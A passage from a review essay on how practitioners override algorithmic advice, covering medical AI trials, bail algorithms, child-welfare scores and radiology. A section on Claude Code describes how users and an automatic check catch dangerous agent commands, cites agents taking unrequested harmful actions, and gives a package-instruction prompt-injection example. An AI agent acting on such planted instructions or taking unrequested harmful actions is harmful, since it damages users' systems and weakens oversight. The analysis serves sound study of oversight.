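- Red means a serious concern. The clinician must read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can then leave the plan unchanged.

The timing of an alert affected how easily clinicians could change their minds. Penda first considered checking each case when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. The developers also had to limit red alerts, because early versions issued too many about incomplete patient histories. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change their habits too drastically, so Penda relaxed the standard.

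### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, some of whom had AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a selection of visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. The improvement grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Among clinicians who had it, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid some mistakes before the software could flag them.

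The physicians judged care from the notes, which is a weakness because AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but seldom wrote down the answer could appear to make fewer errors without treating anyone differently. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several employees of OpenAI, which makes the model, co-wrote the paper.

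Three people from Penda who co-wrote the 2025 study then worked with outside researchers on a randomised trial at the same clinics. This is the trial that Ranji cites against the case for autonomous AI. The trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

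The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who did not know which group each patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

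| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 patients (0.3%) | 17 patients (0.4%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The raw treatment failure rate was slightly lower in the group without AI Consult, but after adjustment the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

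The estimates can point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At another, officers with it saw 90 and officers without it saw 585. Suppose the tool reduces failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.8% at a second clinic. If the AI group sees three-quarters of its patients at the first clinic and the other group sees only a quarter of its patients there, the overall failure rates will be 2.45% with the tool and 1.75% without it, even though the tool helped at both clinics. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, and estimated that AI Consult prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

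Family physicians who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the notes more highly in the AI group. But officers with the tool were no better at deciding when to prescribe antibiotics or malaria drugs, and they diagnosed high blood pressure about as often as officers without it. They spent slightly less on antibiotics, about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, but note that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

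### What clinicians did with red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had the physicians review 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

Officers departed at least partly from the advice in 805 cases. Bad advice can explain only a small part of these departures. The physicians rated all but 82 pieces of advice as safe and appropriate, so at least 723 of the departures were from advice with that rating. The physicians thought the officers' decision to follow or depart from the advice was clinically justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases.

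Those judgments may be too harsh. An officer in the room may have known the patient couldn't afford a test, or may have noticed something that never reached the record. Advice rated "mostly" appropriate may have contained a part the officer was right to leave out. But neither explanation seems likely to account for most of the 716 decisions judged unjustified. Officers had to look at red alerts, but nobody required them to change anything or rewarded them for doing so. The trial therefore measured the effect of advice that officers were free to ignore and usually followed only in part.

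Stricter enforcement might have produced larger effects, but it would have required officers to follow some of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations. Persuasion might also have produced larger effects, since Korom and colleagues saw larger improvements once Penda actively promoted the tool, whereas the trial added no incentives to use it.

### Why better care on paper did not show in patients

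Both Kenyan studies found that AI Consult improved what clinicians wrote and planned, but neither found a clear difference in how patients fared. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, calls the result "reassuring but also sobering". His colleague Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment, so even a meaningful improvement in a clinician's reasoning may have little effect on their recovery.

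A rough calculation suggests that the errors the tool avoided would have caused few treatment failures. The 2025 study's figures imply that more than half of visits without the tool involved a treatment error, by the reviewers' standards. In the trial, 2% of patients seen without the tool had a treatment failure. Even if errors had caused all of those failures, fewer than 4% of errors would have led to one. At that rate, avoiding about seven treatment errors per 100 visits, as the tool did, would prevent at most 2.6 failures per 1,000 patients, unless the tool was especially good at catching dangerous errors.

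A trial would need roughly 85,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, from 2.0% to 1.74%, and more because each officer treats many of them. The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was an ambitious target for advice about mostly minor illnesses. It missed that target, but there may still be a smaller benefit that could matter across a whole country.

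The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. Penda had offered the earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, so many officers in the comparison group had probably used it and may have kept some of what they learned. Penda's clinics also had regular audits and peer review, which left less room for improvement. GPT-4o was already an old model when the results came out in 2026.

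### The stethoscope that doctors stopped using

Clinicians in Nairobi saw AI Consult's red alerts whether they wanted them or not, but doctors in a British trial of an AI stethoscope had to choose to use the system each time.

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 205 general practices in Britain. Doctors in 96 practices received the device and training in its use, while the other 109 practices continued as usual. The stethoscope recorded 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then gave yes-or-no answers for atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), heart valve disease, and a weak heartbeat that suggests heart failure. Under the trial's published protocol, clinicians decided when to use the stethoscope and what to do about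 the result, such as whether to send the patient for more tests.

After 12 months, practices with AI-enabled stethoscopes diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without them (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not increase significantly either.

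After 12 months, 70% of the practices that received the AI stethoscope had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* adds that nearly 40% had stopped completely and that five practices made 34% of all the recordings.

Their reasons were mostly practical and had little to do with trust in the algorithms. Kelshiker says in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with electronic records. Pillay reports that clinicians had to enter the results by hand and sometimes struggled to get a clear recording. When asked what would make them use the device more, they ranked a connection to the records above payment. MYCIN's developers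 had blamed similar inconveniences for its failure to enter routine use.

Doctors exercise decision authority when they choose not to use a system. If a doctor overrides a system, someone can later check which of them was right, but if the doctor never uses the stethoscope, there is no output to check. Busy doctors may have good reason to avoid a device that slows them down, but their choice doesn't show whether its answers were accurate.

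The press first reported the trial as a success. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains that these early reports, in August 2025, relied on comparing patients examined with the stethoscope to similar patients at the other practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease.

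These figures suggest that the stethoscope works well when doctors use it, and both Pillay and the trial's investigators read them that way. But the trial randomly assigned practices, not patients. Doctors chose whom to examine, and presumably used the device more often when they already suspected a heart problem. The researchers matched the examined patients with similar ones, but Lumley points out that the result depends on how good the match was. The comparison also covered only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers couldn't link enough data on the rest.

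The main result gives another reason for caution. Doctors made 12,725 recordings in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so they examined fewer than 2% of them. If the examined patients had an average risk of heart failure, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would raise the practices' total by only about 2%, too little for the trial to detect. But they were older and more of them had high blood pressure and kidney disease, as Florian Klinglmueller notes in a comment on StatsChat. If their risk was three times the average, the same effect would have raised the total by about 7%, but the trial's confidence interval extends only to a 2% rise. This crude estimate suggests that some of the apparent benefit came from which patients doctors chose to examine.

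### Advice that arrives without extra work

Use is often low in trials that let practices decide whether to start using a system. In a German trial, general practitioners had access to software for reviewing patients' medicines. *Patterns of CDSS adoption in primary care* reports that 380 of the 736 participating practices (52%) never used it for a review. Most of those practices had not enrolled any patients in the trial, so they never saw any advice to accept or reject. Among the practices that did enrol patients, only 14% never carried out a review.

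The American trial EAGLE avoided this problem by adding an AI result to a test that doctors were already ordering. The AI analysed routine electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for signs that the heart was pumping too little blood. Pillay says a positive result automatically triggered an alert in the patient's record, recommending an ultrasound scan of the heart. Doctors could still decline to order the scan. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a systematic review, reports that with this kind of system, 2.1% of patients were newly diagnosed with the condition when doctors had the AI result, compared with 1.6% when they did not, or five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

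The comparison with the stethoscope suggests that convenience matters, but the two trials also differed in other ways. Patients who have an electrocardiogram are more likely to have heart disease than the average person registered with a general practice, and an alert that recommends a particular scan gives the doctor a clear next step.

Automatic advice doesn't always change what doctors do. The same review describes a trial of software that searched health records for signs of undiagnosed dementia. When doctors received only the software's flag, 10.3% of patients had a new diagnosis, compared with 12.4% under usual care, and doctors were no more likely to order an assessment. When patients also answered a questionnaire, 15.4% had a new diagnosis. The questionnaire may have helped by adding information missing from the record, or by giving doctors and patients a reason to discuss memory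 problems.

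## What records of overrides show

Hospitals, courts and software companies often log what a system recommended and what the practitioner then did. These logs cover far more decisions than experiments do, and they record practitioners handling real cases at their usual pace. Researchers can use them to count overrides, see which cases lead to them, and compare practitioners.

It is much harder to tell whether an override was right. That depends on what would have happened if the practitioner had followed the system, and the override often prevents anyone from finding out, as when a judge jails a defendant whom a program recommended releasing.

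Comparing overridden cases with the rest doesn't show whether the overrides helped, because practitioners choose which cases to override. Suppose a program recommends sending 1,000 patients home, and a nurse keeps 100 of them in hospital because they look ill. Ten of those 100 get worse, compared with 18 of the 900 who go home. The patients she kept were five times as likely to get worse, but she may still have chosen well, since even more of them might have got worse at home.

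### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, overdoses and drugs that interact badly. A 2006 review of 17 papers, included in van der Sijs's doctoral thesis (2009), found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. At a 410-bed teaching hospital in Baltimore, the rate was 96%, according to HospiMedica's *Computerized Drug Warning Alerts Remain Largely Ignored* (2012). In another study of nearly 30,000 medication orders that set off allergy warnings, physicians overrode the warning in 54% of their decisions, pharmacists in 55% and nurses in 61%, according to *The Hospitalist*. These figures are old, and hospitals may since have replaced or adjusted the software.

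A high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless. In the allergy study, the most common reason doctors gave was that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, which is a good reason and one the software had evidently not taken into account. Others wrote that the patient had no true allergy, or that the benefit outweighed the risk. Stated reasons are weak evidence, though, because people may type anything to clear a warning from the screen. At six American veterans' hospitals, prescribers who overrode a drug interaction warning rarely gave a reason that helped the pharmacist checking the order.

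The 2006 review concluded that overrides may often be justified. But in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, a newer system, reviewers thought that most of the red alerts were sound and most of the clinical officers' responses were unjustified. A high override rate can therefore result from poor warnings or from clinicians ignoring good ones, and a hospital has to review individual cases to find out which is happening.

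When most warnings are unnecessary, the log shows little difference between a careful doctor and a careless one. Suppose five warnings in every 100 concern a real danger. A doctor who reads and correctly judges every warning overrides 95 and stops five dangerous prescriptions, while one who dismisses them all unread overrides 100 and stops none.

Reading warnings carefully also takes time. A doctor who gets 60 warnings a day and spends 20 seconds on each would need 20 minutes to find three real dangers. Many doctors will stop reading, and their formal authority to accept or reject each warning will then have little effect on what patients receive.

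Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that the warnings doctors nearly always dismiss were difficult to switch off safely across a whole hospital. Physicians differ in what they know about drugs, and departments differ in which patients they monitor routinely. A surgeon might learn something from a warning that a kidney specialist finds pointless. Some of the reasons for suppressing warnings were also questionable on safety grounds. The researchers suggest studying warnings that depend on the doctor's specialty, or that appear without interrupting the doctor when the patient's blood tests are up to date and within limits.

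### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In the United States, a judge may require a defendant to post money bail to leave jail before trial. Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky could already see whether software rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new policy that month required them to consider the rating and recommended against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, but judges could still impose it.

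According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the recommendation to do so about two-thirds of the time. The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

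The policy had a larger effect on bail conditions at first. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months (The Intercept, 2020). More than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016, as judges returned to their old habits. In a randomised trial of another pretrial score, the Public Safety Assessment, giving judges the score also made little overall difference.

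Even so, a recommendation can change decisions without adding any information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separates the effect of Kentucky's recommendation from that of the risk rating. The study compares how decisions changed after June 2011 in low- and moderate-risk cases and in high-risk cases, for which the policy made no lenient recommendation. Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of that increase could have come from judges who had ignored the ratings until the policy made them look. Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases, and attributes a 30% to 40% increase in decisions without money bail near the cut-off to the recommendation itself.

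A further check used defendants charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from a low rating for these defendants, but the defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail.

This is compatible with frequent overrides. If decisions without money bail rose from 26% to 39%, for example, they would have increased by half, but judges would still be overruling the recommendation in most cases.

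Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges cover, because a judge who followed it can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. Fear of blame could also explain a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, when a mistake could lose them their job, although their formal authority was unchanged. They went back to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

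Overrides also differed by race. A 2019 study of Kentucky, described by The Intercept, found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate rating. The difference could reflect prejudice or facts about the cases that the rating left out. Either way, when judges can overrule a score, two defendants with the same score may get different decisions.

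### Judges against the algorithm they overrule

The Kentucky figures show how often judges overrode a recommendation, but not whether they were right to. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to answer that question for a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended jailing about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

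By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended, which the researchers call misconduct. This gives a clear standard of accuracy, but a lenient judge and a strict one may predict misconduct equally well and disagree only about how much risk to accept. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 85% the algorithm rated safest. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but wanted to release more people would do as well as the algorithm.

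Some of the defendants the algorithm would have released were in jail, so no one knows how they would have behaved if released. From the bail records alone, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The ends of that range come from assuming that every jailed defendant would have behaved well, or that every one would have behaved badly.

The court in effect assigns judges at random to people arrested at the same time and place, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. This makes a better estimate possible. Some judges release nearly all of the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores, and the outcomes of their cases show how that whole group would behave if released, including people like those whom stricter judges jailed.

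Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers extend the trend in misconduct across judges' release rates. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of a group see misconduct in 12% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending a straight line through those points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. Without random assignment of cases to judges, this estimate would be unreliable, because the lenient judges might have had easier cases. The researchers drew such lines for a series of risk cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

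By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 69% of judges did worse than random selection, although that figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The other 10% beat the algorithm.

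A rough calculation from the averages shows how poorly the judges chose whom to jail. Out of every 1,000 defendants, they released about 830, of whom 15.9%, or 132, missed court or were arrested again. If they had released all 1,000, an estimated 14.7%, or 147, would have done so. Jailing 170 people therefore prevented misconduct by about 15 of them, or 9%, a lower rate than among those released. The estimate depends on extending the line to a release rate of 100%, and its margin of error runs from 0% to about 20% of those jailed. Even the top of that range is only slightly above the rate among those released.

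Angelova and colleagues checked whether judges predicted poorly because they were pursuing some other goal. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violence. About a third of the judges produced a smaller racial gap than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so a concern for fairness does not explain the poor predictions.

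However, these judges had little chance to learn from the defendant. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, lasted less than five minutes, and typically included no questions from the judge. A judge who questions defendants and hears from their lawyers might find more good reasons to overrule the algorithm. Some apparent overrides may also have resulted from defendants' poverty, because the study counts people who could not pay money bail as jailed, even though the judge might have expected them to pay.

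According to Angelova and colleagues, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. Among the judges, however, override frequency had no significant relationship with accuracy, so a court that disciplined its most frequent overriders would have disciplined accurate judges as well as inaccurate ones.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

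The strongest evidence for discretion comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers take reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Software gives them a risk score calculated from public records about the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a fault made the software display wrong scores, and found that workers rejected many of them.

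The fault let researchers avoid part of the problem with override records. They could work out the score that the software should have shown, so they could identify faulty recommendations without knowing what later happened to the child. The result differs sharply from the heart-sound experiment, in which participants abandoned correct answers because a broken system contradicted them. This is probably because call workers had more information. They heard the caller's account of what had happened, while participants in the experiment had little beyond the recording that the AI had supposedly analysed.

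Also in the workers' favor, Cheng and colleagues found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was smaller under the workers' decisions than it would have been under the software's scores alone.

Both findings have limits. A correctly calculated score is only an estimate, so a worker who rejected a faulty score may still have made the wrong decision about the family. Workers may also find it easier to notice a score that conflicts with the caller's account than one that is wrong but plausible. When they decide against an investigation, continuing abuse may never come to light, so it is hard to check their judgment against what happened.

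A smaller racial gap in investigation rates does not show that decisions became more accurate. Suppose the software would investigate 60% of reports about Black children and 40% of reports about white children. If workers reversed a quarter of all its decisions at random, the rates would become 55% and 45%. The gap would fall from 20 points to 10 without anyone having considered the facts of a case. Allegheny's workers evidently did better than random reversal, since they rejected faulty scores in particular.

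### Urgent care by video

A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* compared an AI system's first recommendations with physicians' final decisions in virtual urgent care. Patients answered about 25 questions in a K Health app. The AI used their answers and medical records to recommend a diagnosis and treatment, and a physician saw the patient by video. Shahriar describes the results and their weaknesses in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*.

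The study analysed 461 visits. The physician and the AI agreed completely in 262 and differed in the other 199. Physician reviewers rated the AI's decisions optimal or reasonable in 86% of the cases they judged, and the physicians' decisions in 79%. In 111 of the disagreements, at least one side's decision was inadequate or potentially harmful. The physician's decision was worse in 71 of these cases and the AI's in 40.

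Assuming the physicians had read the AI's advice, only 36% of their consequential departures from it were improvements, too few to raise the number of good decisions. In the other 88 disagreements, both decisions were at least reasonable, so counting every disagreement as an error by one side would have exaggerated how much the disagreements mattered.

Shahriar, a resident physician in Chicago, doubts the ratings themselves. The reviewers knew which decisions came from the AI. K Health helped extract, rate and analyse the data, and eight of its employees were authors. In 114 of the 199 disagreements, reviewers differed so widely about the quality of care that a third reviewer had to join them. If experts disagree that much about coughs and urinary infections, a seven-point lead could depend on who did the rating.

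The selection of cases also favoured the AI. The study covered common complaints and left out another 133 visits because the AI's confidence in its answer was too low. Physicians couldn't choose which patients to treat. A system that can detect when its answer is uncertain is useful, but the comparison doesn't cover the cases in which patients most needed the physician.

### Approving what a coding agent does

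Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and carries out actions such as running commands or deleting files. It originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed its settings. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Doctors who dismiss 96% of warnings and engineers who approve 97% of requests are both clicking the button that lets work continue, even though the doctors seem to be rejecting the software and the engineers accepting it. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so approving them was right. The approval rate alone can't show whether the engineers would have stopped a dangerous one.

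Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, a feature in which a separate automatic check approves or blocks each action.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
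|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode. The share testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The table also shows that a human reviewer would have added little to auto mode. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, testers caught six, or 5%. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because testers mostly caught commands that auto mode would have blocked.

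Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the test has weaknesses. Testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The 89% figure covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would score 100% but be useless, so a fair comparison also needs the rates at which people and auto mode block harmless commands.

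Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and the users in the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did.

In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He would like more independent confirmation of how well it resists attack, and points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. As a hard case, he describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running tests, a command that would look like an ordinary part of the job.

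Engineers can let an AI agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in records of Claude Code use. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

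Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but people who no longer approve each step can only object by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if users paid less attention overall. Many interruptions were also not corrections. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, users had interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users interrupted because they had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. The records do not show how many serious mistakes went by without an interruption.

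### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The bail study offers the closest look at people who override well. More accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as less accurate ones, and the defendants in both groups' overrides were similar on the facts the algorithm used. The judges differed in how they used other facts. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the algorithm's facts alone. The more accurate judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the additional facts they considered must have helped. The less accurate judges did worse than their model, which suggests that the additional facts mostly misled them.

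The weaker judges gave too much weight to an address in another state, which predicted little, and too little to warning signs noted by court staff, such as a threat to a victim. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, they rated race and other demographic factors as far more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail as less important.

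A good override therefore seems to require a relevant fact that the system lacks, such as the professor's broken leg, a patient's earlier safe use of a drug, or what a caller tells a child protection worker. Having more facts isn't enough, because the weaker judges had the same reports as the better ones.

Medical guidelines are rules for the average patient, so departing from them can be wise or careless. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from atrial fibrillation guidelines. They also cite Finkelstein and others (2022), who found that physicians and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less than other people do. Greater knowledge may be the reason, but the finding does not show that those departures improved anyone's health.

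People also need enough time and attention to recognise a relevant fact. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Engineers may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, but a plan also gives them more to judge than a single action does, and they review plans less often. Organisations that want useful overrides could ask people for fewer decisions and give them more information for each one.

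Judges who overrule the algorithm well might also be given more authority to do so. Judges who did better than others in the first half of their cases tended to do so again in the second, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, even after more than three years of records. Experience, political party and legal training did not help predict who did better. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but that is a weak basis for deciding whether a particular judge should be free to overrule the algorithm.

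## How the work and skills of practitioners changed

Override records show what practitioners decided but little about the work behind each decision. Researchers have studied that work by asking practitioners what they want from a system, watching them use one, and measuring their performance before and after it was introduced.

### What doctors ask for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors, 41% of the 149 in that group who received the questionnaire.

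The physicians rated 15 possible features of such a program from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). They rated the ability to explain its advice highest, with an average of 1.42, followed by availability at any time and place, with 1.14. They gave −0.45 to the demand that a program never make a wrong diagnosis, and their lowest rating, −0.80, to the idea that a program should become the standard for acceptable medical practice.

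The survey had no question about who should have the final say, so it offers only indirect evidence about decision authority. The physicians surveyed accepted programs that helped them more readily than programs that took over tasks they had always done themselves. Their dislike of a standard set by a computer also suggests that they didn't want to be judged by whether they had followed the program.

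Teach and Shortliffe predicted from doctors' stated preferences that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. MYCIN, which Shortliffe had helped to build, could explain every step of its reasoning, but hospitals still didn't use it. Explanations were clearly not enough for hospitals to adopt a program, though they may have been necessary.

The course led doctors to demand more of the technology. Among the half who completed the questionnaire again afterwards, the average rating across all 15 features rose from 0.44 to 0.72. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect very different results from a national survey, but they conceded that nearly all the participants had academic ties. Doctors in private practice had lower expectations of the technology.

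Two surveys from 2026 show that AI use has spread while attitudes to control have changed little. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected voluntary responses from 1,692 American physicians in January and February. The association does not explain how it recruited them. The association reports in its summary that more than 80% use AI professionally, twice the share in 2023. The exact figure is 81%, which includes the 9% of respondents who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who named at least one use rose from 38% in 2023 to 72%, so reported use almost doubled.

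Most of that use was only indirectly related to the decisions under debate. The most common task was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

The most widely circulated figure on authority comes from a much smaller poll. Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up* reports that 99% of physicians want physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Sermo, which runs an online survey platform, polled 116 clinicians within five hours on 30 July 2026. If all of them answered the question, 99% is all but one. Sermo calls them all physicians, but some were nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

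They were divided on more specific questions. Asked whether AI recommendations should ever go straight to patients without a physician's review, 42% said review should always be required, 49% would allow exceptions in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 9% would allow it in most situations. Agreement with a broad statement about final authority evidently leaves room for some autonomous systems. A clinician can, without contradiction, want the final say over her own patients' care and still let a program tell someone how to treat a cold.

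These answers are not evidence that doctors use their authority well. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers thought most responses to red alerts were unjustified. Doctors also have a professional interest in keeping control, so they would probably favour it in a survey whether or not it helped patients.

### Radiologists and answers without reasons

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI*, studied what radiologists did with AI advice that came without an explanation. Over ten months, they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They documented over 1,000 diagnoses in three departments and interviewed radiologists.

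In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's output. The output differed from their opinion in most of the cases the researchers observed. The departments handled those disagreements very differently.

| Diagnosis | What the AI displayed | What radiologists could check it against | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles on a CT scan | Many thin cross-sections, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Examined the area again and often changed their diagnosis |
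| Breast cancer | Shapes on a mammogram | Several views, earlier images and medical records, with under three minutes per patient on average | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark |
| Bone age in children | An age in years and months | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked at the same images again and kept their own answer |

The lung radiologists couldn't see why the AI had marked a spot, but they could investigate it themselves by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring tissue and comparing earlier scans. In one case, the AI marked three areas that a radiologist had not flagged. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist was so used to the tool that when it failed to load, she put the case aside and called a technician before reluctantly finishing without it.

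Breast radiologists saw more than 100 patients a day. Spending an extra 30 seconds per patient checking the AI's unexplained marks would add 50 minutes to the day. One radiologist called the AI "just another step for me to do". A radiologist also explained that she had no reason to cancel a biopsy just because the software left a suspicious area unmarked. A missing mark therefore couldn't reduce her work, while each extra mark gave her something else to look at.

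The bone-age tool had agreed with radiologists on whether a child's development was normal in over 95% of published test cases. At Urbanside, radiologists still often disagreed with it about the age itself. They matched each X-ray to standard images one year apart, whereas the tool produced answers such as "11 years 8 months". One radiologist said that if anyone asked how she knew it was 11 years and 8 months, she would have no answer. Developers could have made the tool highlight the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the result, but the version at Urbanside lacked this feature.

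Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's answers: the tool reduced their uncertainty, they had enough time to investigate, and their scans gave them more to investigate with. The departments differed in several ways at once, so the study cannot show how much each reason mattered. It also lacked long-term patient results, so nobody knows whether the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss so many marks.

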